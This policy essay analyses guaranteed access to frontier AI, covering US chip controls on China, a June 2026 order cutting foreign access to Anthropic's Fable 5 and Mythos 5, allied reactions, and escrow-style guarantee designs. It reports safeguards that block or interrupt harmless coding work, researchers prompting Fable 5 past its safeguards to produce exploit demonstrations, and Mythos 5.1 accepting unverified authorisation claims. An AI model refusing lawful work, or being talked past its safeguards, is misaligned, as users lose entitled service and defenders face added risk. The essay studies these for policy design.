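China was trying to build its own chip industry before the US export controls of 2022. The government created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic production the following year. Chinese officials then saw what a cutoff could do when the United States sanctioned the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019. The 2022 controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers more customers, because Chinese AI companies had little reason to struggle with weaker domestic chips while they could buy Nvidia's best. In 2024 the government added a third investment fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

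China's response when the United States relaxed the controls is better evidence of a lasting effect. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In early 2026, customs officials at first held up the H200. The government may have wanted to protect Huawei's market or get a better offer, or it may have worried that Washington could track or disable the chips. Whatever the reason, China kept hedging after supply returned. American policy had changed three times in nine months, so Chinese buyers had little reason to expect the latest offer to last.

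China cannot yet fully replace foreign AI chips with its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Chinese manufacturers do lack the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them together, which uses a lot of electricity.

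Chinese companies also kept getting American chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a much larger alleged scheme. Other Chinese companies legally rented computing power in foreign data centres. A country that can get chips in these ways has less to gain from an agreement that would let it buy them openly.

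Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier despite their limited supply of chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the leading American reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 2,048 of the slower chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China before the 2023 rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the previous year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek might have done better without the controls, so R1 doesn't prove that they failed.

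China also had exports to withhold, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended some of its own export rules in return. Few other countries could bargain this way. Throughout these disputes, Washington asked China for revenue, minerals and other trade concessions, but did not offer chips in return for limits on Chinese AI, so nobody knows how Beijing would have responded to such an offer.

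### Sorting the rest of the world into tiers

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that made access to chips conditional for most of the world. The United States and 18 allies formed a top group with almost unrestricted access. The rule largely barred sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. The more than a hundred countries in between could each import a total of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and technology, and individual companies could receive more if they met security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

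Some EU and NATO members were in the top group and others were in the middle group. Poland, Portugal and Greece, which belong to both organizations, were in the middle group. The European Commission objected that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and wanted them all to have unlimited access to chips. Poland's government also complained. Few of the middle countries were likely to need 50,000 advanced chips soon, so their lower rank probably bothered them at least as much as the limit.

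The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The four months of complaints are therefore little evidence of how these governments would have behaved under the rule. Some might have signed agreements with Washington to get a larger allowance, and others might have sought chips from Huawei.

The United Arab Emirates changed its behaviour to get chips. Under American pressure, the country's leading AI company, G42, sold its investments in China and began removing Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the American and Emirati governments helped negotiate the assurances attached to the deal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. By then the Trump administration had dropped the Biden administration's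 country tiers for chip exports, but it still attached security conditions to large sales.

The Emirates was aligning itself with the United States as its supplier, not accepting restraint, since it wanted the chips in order to do more with AI. Moving away from Chinese suppliers was also the opposite of hedging, because it left the Emirates more vulnerable to an American cutoff. It seems to have judged that a closer relationship with Washington would protect its supply better than a second supplier would.

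### The model cutoff of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, an AI model for the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals either model without a licence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government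 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The table follows the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), with later reports for September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
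|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | US order and shutdown | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce approves a list of users | No customers | More than 100 American institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | No customers until the next day | A set of American organisations |
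| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public worldwide | A set of American organisations |
| 10 September | EU confirms its access | The public worldwide | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

Some early testers of Mythos, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to an older preview after the shutdown, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

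Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after June, because lifting the export controls did not restore foreign access. On 30 June, Lutnick announced that exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 no longer required a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The next day, Anthropic added a line to its post saying that access to both was "now restored". But in the same post, the company said that only American organisations had Mythos 5 back and that it was still working with the government on extending access to foreign partners. Foreign organisations could therefore legally receive Mythos 5, but Anthropic was not yet supplying it to them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

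### Why customers could not have prevented it

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers used prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was ordinary defensive work. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those results are right, the cutoff denied foreigners little that they couldn't already get from a Chinese model, at least for this task. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and passing a test that a small model can also pass doesn't show that Kimi is as capable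 as Fable in general. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

The terms for ending the controls also concerned Anthropic, not its users. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to proactively look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. A foreign bank or hospital that had followed every rule still lost the model, and better behaviour would not have brought it back sooner. Such a cutoff can't encourage restraint, because it doesn't depend on what the customer does.

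There was one partial exception. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the US government had worried that an earlier Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. A customer might therefore improve its chances of being trusted by avoiding Chinese partners, as G42 had done. But that would again be alignment with the United States and would not limit the customer's own AI.

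Customers also had little protection in their contracts. Solicitors Journal (2026) describes research by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which found that suppliers' standard terms put most of the risk of losing access on the customer. Many providers may suspend a service when the law requires it. They often treat government orders as force majeure, an event outside their control that excuses them from delivering, while the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers can sometimes negotiate for notice, lower fees or the right to leave without penalty. None of these terms would keep a critical service running, so the journal advises companies not to build such a service around a single model.

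### Allies ask to be "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. Several delegations raised wider access with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The leaders discussed letting selected "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, which suggests the idea was still at an early stage.

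Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a blog's copy of a New York Post story, quotes an unnamed American official who called any national exemption "completely illogical". The sourcing is thin, but the account fits the list that Lutnick approved on 26 June, which included only American organisations. But he allowed those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's, to use Mythos 5, so a British engineer at a listed American company regained access before the British government did.

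Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in the letter approving that list, wrote that his department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Neither the assessment nor the list gave foreign governments published criteria they could try to meet. Omran Sharaf, the Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that partners should help set such controls so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

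Bargaining was the fastest reaction and the one most clearly caused by the order, but how much it achieved is unclear. Fable 5 returned to everyone at the same time, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, and American companies wanted it back as much as foreign governments did. Inside the United States, a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), questioned what appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. Former Trump adviser Dean Ball told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the abrupt removal had made the strategy behind the administration's AI export programme irrelevant. That programme, which Trump created in July 2025, packages American chips, models and software for sale to allies. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s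 latest models scorches its hopes*, also expects the episode to hurt those exports, since other governments already wanted more control over their AI. Washington's wish to keep foreign customers may have restrained it more than their bargaining did.

### The EU's requests and plans

The order made an existing negotiation harder. The EU had been asking for access to Mythos since shortly after Anthropic previewed it in April. By early June, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed American permission to share the model, and European officials were discussing this with Washington.

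Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access days after Anthropic had offered it, though the EU seems to have lost mostly an offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic proposed access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, and that the two sides then spent months negotiating the type and scope of access. The Commission did not confirm until September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, and the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. A promise to provide "Mythos" would therefore be worth rather little unless it covered later versions.

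In the meantime, the Commission pointed out that it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. But OpenAI delayed the full release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the American government's request and first gave it only to vetted partners, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Buying from two American companies protects a customer if one of them fails, but not against an order from Washington. Chatham House notes that other countries prefer China's openly available models, which would avoid that problem. Many users had adopted those models well before June, however, so their popularity is not evidence of a reaction to the cutoff.

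The most obvious European hedge, the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, predates the American order. The Commission announced its plans for the act in April 2025 and published the proposal in early June 2026. The act would expand data centres in the EU, support AI research and push public bodies towards European cloud providers. Solicitors Journal predicted that officials in Brussels would treat the cutoff as vindication, but questioned whether the EU could create a strong AI industry through laws and subsidies so late.

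A later European plan is more plausibly a response to restrictions on access. At a Paris meeting on 2 and 3 December 2026, Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI, Siemens and four other companies agreed to work together on computing capacity, chip design and industrial AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The plan still departs only modestly from earlier policy. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, had already become a leading shareholder in Mistral, France's main AI developer, in 2025. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total, which is small compared with the $109 billion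 of private American AI investment in 2024.

Most of Europe's hedging would also depend on American chips. In a press article reposted on the blog Leituras and Reading (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that an administration that has just refused a country access to Fable would sell it enough chips to train an unrestricted copy. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, says in the same article that every nation will now ask what it needs for sovereignty. Both are probably right, and the cutoff gave governments more reason to hedge but didn't make hedging any easier.

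### Britain's AI testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which requires a different kind of access from using one in a hospital or a bank. Anthropic wrote that the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. But the Trump administration later asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute.

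The administration reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to questions about it, so what is known about the dispute comes from press reports. Business Standard had reported in September that the institute, one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, had not received the latest version. That is consistent with the reported request but doesn't prove that it was the reason.

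It is also unclear why the administration changed its mind. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents, so the reversal may have been part of a wider change in policy rather than a concession to Britain. The British government had set up the institute in 2023 and launched a fund for domestic AI companies before the June cutoff, so neither was a response to these disputes.

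A state that trails the leader in an access agreement would need such testing to know how far behind it is. The British dispute suggests that even a close ally with recognised expertise can't assume it will be able to do this testing.

### Pax Silica offers alignment without assured access

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI among friendly countries. It began in late 2025, before Anthropic's models were shut down. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the Commission joined on behalf of the EU on 25 June, while the models were still unavailable. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity that day.

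The EU had presumably decided to join Pax Silica before 12 June, but it could have postponed the signing in protest and did not. A. J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios he thought governments had concluded that they would join, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". On that view, a government can move closer to a supplier while hedging against it, as the EU was doing.

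In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan as members of the initiative. He reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to Anews, the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure, reduce excessive dependence by diversifying their supply chains, and set up working groups on matters including AI adoption and security.

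The San Francisco declaration does not assure anyone access to AI. Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*, an Italian analysis, describes it as a non-binding political understanding that allocates no money and divides no production or technology among the signatories. It guarantees Europe no share of chips, data centres or models. Article IV of the NPT is also vague about who must supply what, but NPT members did undertake to help one another. The declaration also does not call for its signatories to limit their own AI, so it contains neither the assured access nor the restraint that make up a peaceful-use bargain.

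Key4biz's main concern is that European governments could coordinate restrictions on sensitive technology without an equivalent assurance of receiving any. The Commission had objected to vague definitions, a reference to "superintelligence" and possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) appeared three days before the signing. The EU was not among the first signatories, but officials expected it to join soon afterwards with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Britain and Japan, which had less say over American models than they wanted, signed at once and may have thought that staying outside would leave them with even less.

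### How this compares with the nuclear supply shocks

The American restrictions on nuclear supply in 1974 and 1978 gave customers more time to adjust than the cutoff of Fable 5 did. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders but kept its existing contracts, and in 1978 Congress allowed about two years before applying its new conditions to old contracts. Anthropic's customers had no warning and nothing in reserve. In Europe, the 1974 halt strengthened the case for Urenco and Eurodif, and the order of June 2026 did the same for the EU's cloud and AI plans, all of which already existed. But Urenco could enrich uranium with European centrifuges, whereas Europe's AI developers still depend on American-designed chips. The cutoff of Fable 5 also lasted less than three weeks, which is long enough to alarm a government but may not sustain years of spending on an alternative. The chip controls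 on China have lasted much longer and, like the foreign pressure on Brazil's enrichment programme, have strengthened an existing wish for self-sufficiency.

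## Can AI access be guaranteed without passing on the dangerous capability?

Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because they had only remote access to it. If they had held the model's weights, no order from Washington could have taken it back, but nobody could have stopped them from removing its safeguards. Other forms of access fall between these extremes, and they differ in how far a customer can rely on them and how much dangerous capability they pass on.

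### Five things a supplier could provide

| Form of access | What the recipient gains | Dangerous capability that may leak | Who can cut it off | What remains after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | One service, such as checking software for flaws | Little, if users can't redirect it to other tasks | The supplier or its government | Completed work |
| Hosted access to a safeguarded model | A general tool on which local firms can build products | Whatever users get past the safeguards, and answers that help train other models | The supplier or its government | Past answers, and software that needs a new model |
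| Chips in the recipient's territory | Computing power for running or training models | The means to train or run a model without safeguards | The host government; foreign suppliers can stop repairs and new deliveries | Working chips, which age |
| Model weights | Private use, and freedom to adapt the model | The model's full capability, and copies for others | Nobody outside the country, for that version | The model, without updates |
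| Know-how | People who can build, adapt and test models | Methods that also help with frontier training | Nobody, once people have learned it | The knowledge, if the people stay |

A finished application can bring some of the benefit of a powerful model to people who are not allowed to use the model directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Claude Security, an application that scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, even though it runs on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly. But the supplier decides which applications exist, so a ministry that wants a tool for a minority language or a regional crop disease may find that nobody makes one.

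With hosted access, local developers can build such tools themselves. If the service ends, they still have their software, but it won't work until they connect it to another model and test it again.

Chips are the most flexible of the five. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues note that a recipient can use computing power to train models, adapt existing ones or run applications. They doubt that leading states will buy chips for other governments and suggest subsidised cloud computing instead. The provider can expand or withdraw this as needed, which leaves the recipient as exposed as a user of a hosted model. If the chips are in the recipient's own territory, the supplier can still limit sales to fewer than frontier training requires, because running a model for a health service takes far fewer chips than training a frontier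 model. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that training took $78 million worth of computing for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though both models are now old.

Chips are of little use without a model to run on them. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two open-weight models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. ORF Middle East calls the release a Chinese "counter-offer" to the American restrictions on Mythos. A country that runs such a model on its own chips has an AI service that no foreign supplier can switch off, though probably not the best one available.

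A supplier could also give a model's weights to a few trusted operators, an option between hosting the model and publishing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a pilot project in which allied countries would train a model on a jointly owned cluster and could then transfer it to a licensed operator in each country. Belfield compares the cluster to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to nuclear power stations. The comparison makes the plan look safer than it is, because a power station uses up its fuel and cannot enrich it further, while an operator with the weights can use all of the model's capabilities for as long as it likes.

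A supplier can't take back know-how, but a recipient country can lose it when the people it has trained emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were staying there in 2022.

### The control that stops misuse also threatens supply

A supplier that can end access can stop a customer from using a model to attack someone. It can also cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong, and its government can order it to. The customer therefore has reason to hedge even if the supplier has never misused this power. Handing over the model's weights would reassure the customer but make everyone else less safe, because the customer could copy the weights, lose them to thieves or strip out the safeguards.

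The severity of this conflict depends on what the model can do. A supplier could hand over a translation tool permanently, because hardly anyone could do much harm with it, but the conflict is severe for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. A sensible guarantee might make the harmless services irrevocable and attach conditions only to the dangerous ones, if the supplier can separate the two.

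Hardware might reduce the conflict between guaranteeing access and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own use. A supplier could irrevocably share a model with another state's chips. The recipient could use the model in private but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. If this worked, the recipient would be almost as sure of keeping access as if it owned the weights, but it could not pass them on.

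The safeguards would have to withstand a government that had the chips and years to attack them. They might also need repairs. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and installed it on its own servers. Nobody can repair safeguards that can't be changed, but a supplier that can send compulsory repairs can probably also send an update that disables the model.

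The same hardware would allow mutual vetoes, with each bloc of states able to disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew an operating licence. Two well-matched powers might then each hesitate to cut the other off. A small country would have nothing to disable in return, and one more foreign government would be able to shut down its data centres.

### One model sold in two forms

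Suppliers already try to separate harmless from dangerous uses of a single model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. On Fable, a probe (a small detector that reads the model's internal activity) screens every exchange for signs of cybersecurity work. If it flags an exchange, a separate AI model helps decide whether to block it. When an exchange is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic found that the safeguards triggered consistently across its cyber tests, and concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

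The company allows some security work. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in a program's source code, the readable version that defenders usually have, but not in the compiled version that a computer runs, because that is more often an attacker's method. This division is reasonable, but some legitimate researchers have only the compiled version. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work, though less than Fable 5 did at launch.

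In June, Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September it had a verification programme for life scientists and expected to add Mythos 5.1 to a similar programme for cybersecurity soon. These checks matter because the model cannot reliably identify who is using it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

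One of Anthropic's June safeguards restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. A revision of the model's system card describes a safeguard that switches to an Opus model for such work. In principle, a supplier could sell a country a capable assistant for almost everything except building a rival to it, much as an exporter can sell reactor fuel without selling centrifuges. But frontier research consists largely of ordinary programming and mathematics, so a determined customer could probably still get a lot of help by asking for the parts separately.

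OpenAI separates the uses of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. By this, OpenAI means that Astra, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the widely available version can review code and repair flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The testers with full access include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure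 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations, and it will decide when to admit more. A foreign central bank may need the restricted functions just as much, but it cannot compel a private American company to provide them, as ORF Middle East observes of Mythos.

The published evidence suggests that these separations hold fairly well but not completely. Anthropic considers its safeguards extremely difficult to get around, "though not impossible", and had found no bypass of the most serious kind for Fable 5.1. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to evade its rules, Astra refused about nine in ten requests, compared with about six in ten for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of protection check what the model lets through. Most of these results come from the companies' own tests. An intelligence service could spend longer looking for a bypass and would have no reason to publish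 one if it found it.

OpenAI warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task that runs through the company's interface for other software will stop. For a hospital that relies on such software overnight, that interruption would be a small supply cutoff. An access guarantee would therefore have to specify how often safeguards may interrupt lawful work.

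The bigger limitation is that both companies rely on controls around the model. Anyone who held Fable 5.1's weights would also hold Mythos 5.1. Astra's weights would retain its training to refuse, but further training might remove it, and the supplier's classifiers and account checks would no longer apply. Separating beneficial uses from dangerous ones therefore works mainly for hosted access and applications, which a supplier can most easily cut off.

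### Nuclear locks and the limits of teaching

A country that runs a model itself needs to know how to keep it safe, but a supplier might worry that teaching this would also reveal how it builds its models. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when countries share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. Countries have a reason to share it, since an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war, but they have often refused.

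Permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, became harder to share without revealing how the weapons worked. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers who knew the principle could design their own without seeing an American warhead. In later weapons the lock was built into the warhead's inner workings. The Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s, partly because it might have revealed too much about American weapons.

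Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. A supplier can share a simple safety measure as general information, but a complex one depends on practical knowledge that engineers rarely write down. Engineers from both sides then have to work together for a long time, and each side may learn things the other wanted to keep secret. Help is therefore safest when the recipient can build its own version from the principle alone.

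Recipients can also distrust the safeguards. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to help guard its nuclear weapons, but Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the warheads. A government offered foreign chips with built-in safeguards might well suspect that the chips contain a similar switch.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of nuclear weapon locks to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer for America's own sake, but that technical cooperation could also advance Chinese capabilities. Procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents are a safer subject for cooperation. The paper adds that experts cooperate more easily when they have dealt with one another before.

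Some parts of a safety system may be safe to share even when other parts would help attackers. Anthropic, for example, has published the two-stage design of its cyber safeguards, and another developer could copy the principle. But it trained its classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and disguised attacks, and sharing those examples with a rival would also teach it how to carry out attacks. Sharing the principle seems safe enough, but it gives a country only safety know-how, not a useful model, so it can support an access guarantee but not replace one.

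### A reserve for AI, as an illustration

Governments already want something like guaranteed access to AI. According to an analysis in Lawfare, national AI projects aim, among other things, to keep essential AI services running during disruptions and to reduce dependence on a single provider. The analysis counted roughly 40 such projects in about 30 countries in 2024. An essay in The Asset argues that for most countries, reliable access to frontier models matters more than owning one, because even a government that spent tens of billions of dollars would struggle to compete with the largest companies.

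The design below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It adapts the IAEA's fuel reserve to a country that has accepted limits on its own frontier AI and normally uses a hosted model.

| Part of the guarantee | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | Two companies under different governments, each ready to take over the other's essential work |
| Computing capacity | Enough for hospitals, power grids and similar services, reserved in two countries |
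| Escrow | A custodian holds encrypted weights together with their safeguards; any three of five institutions can unlock them |
| Release | Essential services have been down for three days and the recipient has no finding of serious misuse against it |
| Judging compliance | A panel independent of supplier and recipient decides within 14 days |
| Notice | 90 days before a suspension, except for the particular function that someone is misusing |

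Whether a single event can stop every supplier matters more than how many suppliers there are. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance every year of cutting off a compliant customer. With one supplier, the chance of ten years without a cutoff is about 60 percent. With two that decide independently, the chance of going ten years without both cutting the customer off in the same year is about 97.5 percent. If both suppliers take orders from the same government, the second may add almost no protection.

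The reserved computing capacity has the same problem. If ten countries each need 1,000 chips for essential services and cutoffs affect one country at a time, a shared reserve of 1,000 chips is enough. If an order like that of June 2026 affected all foreign customers at once, the countries would need 10,000. Leaving so many chips idle would be expensive, so the operators could rent them out in normal times to customers who accept interruptions.

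When the escrow's conditions were met, a licensed operator would run the model on the reserved chips with its safeguards on, and the recipient would regain hosted access without receiving the weights. If the escrow handed over the weights, any country could obtain the full capability of a model like Mythos by waiting for its supplier to fail. Even so, every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and the recipient would have to trust the operator and the panel instead of the original supplier.

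### Bankruptcy, politics and misuse

The arrangement would work best when a supplier fails commercially. If a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws a model, nobody questions the recipient's conduct, and the reserve can cover the gap until the second supplier takes over. Software customers already use escrow this way for programs they depend on. The main legal difficulty is that a bankrupt AI company's weights may be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would rather sell them to one buyer than let an operator use them. The supplier would therefore have to grant the operator rights that survive bankruptcy.

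In a political cutoff, the supplier's government forbids the service even though the recipient has kept its commitments. Contracts between companies would not help, because a government can override them. The weights would have to be abroad before the dispute began, under an export licence that already permitted their release. That government must control no more than two of the five institutions holding parts of the key, and the reserved chips must not depend on licences that it renews.

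A government would be reluctant to agree to such a guarantee because it would lose a source of power over other countries. It might agree if it valued the recipient's restraint more than that power, and it could still act against proven misuse. Even then, a later government could press the custodian, or the country where the chips were located, to refuse a release. The guarantee would make a political cutoff slower and harder, but not impossible.

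The order of June 2026 would have raised a further difficulty. The US government was worried about a flaw in the model's safeguards, and a copy in escrow would have had the same flaw. The rules could therefore provide for releasing an earlier model when the supplier's government makes a specific safety claim, while the panel examines that claim. Customers would lose some quality but keep the service. Fable 5.1 already uses an older model as a fallback for individual requests.

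The guarantee should not protect a recipient from losing supply after proven misuse. If it did, it would remove the penalty that seems to have made civilian nuclear supply useful for encouraging restraint. Suppose inspectors show that a government has used its access to train a forbidden frontier model. The suppliers could end general access, and the panel could bar any release from escrow. Finished applications for hospitals might continue, since they contribute little to the forbidden work and patients did not break the agreement. These measures are possible only because the recipient never received the weights.

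Most disputes would begin with an unproven accusation. If service continued until the panel decided, a guilty government would have two more weeks, which is long enough to carry out an attack. If service stopped at once, a supplier could punish an innocent customer with a false accusation. In the illustration, the supplier can block the disputed function immediately while everything else continues. This works when the misuse is specific, such as an attempt to break into a foreign network, but it works badly when the suspect activity is general programming, because blocking that would stop most of what the customer does.

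*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives an idea of what a compliance body could check, including how much computing a country had used for training, the type and size of the model it had built, whether the model had passed safety tests before release and what limits the developer had placed on its use. But like the IAEA, such a body would depend on states to act on its findings, because governments run export controls. Supplier states would have to commit in advance, in their own export laws, to follow its decisions. The body would also have to judge facts that a government can hide. A country with a secret training project might keep a clean record until after the reserve had been used.

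### A stockpiled model ages

Uranium in a fuel bank remains useful for years, but a reactor uses it up. Model weights can be used repeatedly without being consumed. However, because "Today's breakthrough becomes tomorrow's baseline," as *The Asset* puts it, they become outdated as newer models improve.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. The company reports that Fable 5.1, released 84 days after Fable 5, matched or exceeded it on tests of extended coding work at roughly half the cost per task. A country that had stored Fable 5 in June would therefore have been paying about twice as much by September as users of Fable 5.1 for the same coding work. If costs kept halving at that pace, the stored model would cost about 4.5 times as much per task as the newest one after six months and about 20 times as much after a year. At half that pace, the ratio after a year would be about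 4.5.

This estimate rests on one pair of releases, measured by the company that sells the models. It also covers only cost, and a newer model may do things that the stored one can't do at any price. Progress may also be slower in other kinds of work than in coding.

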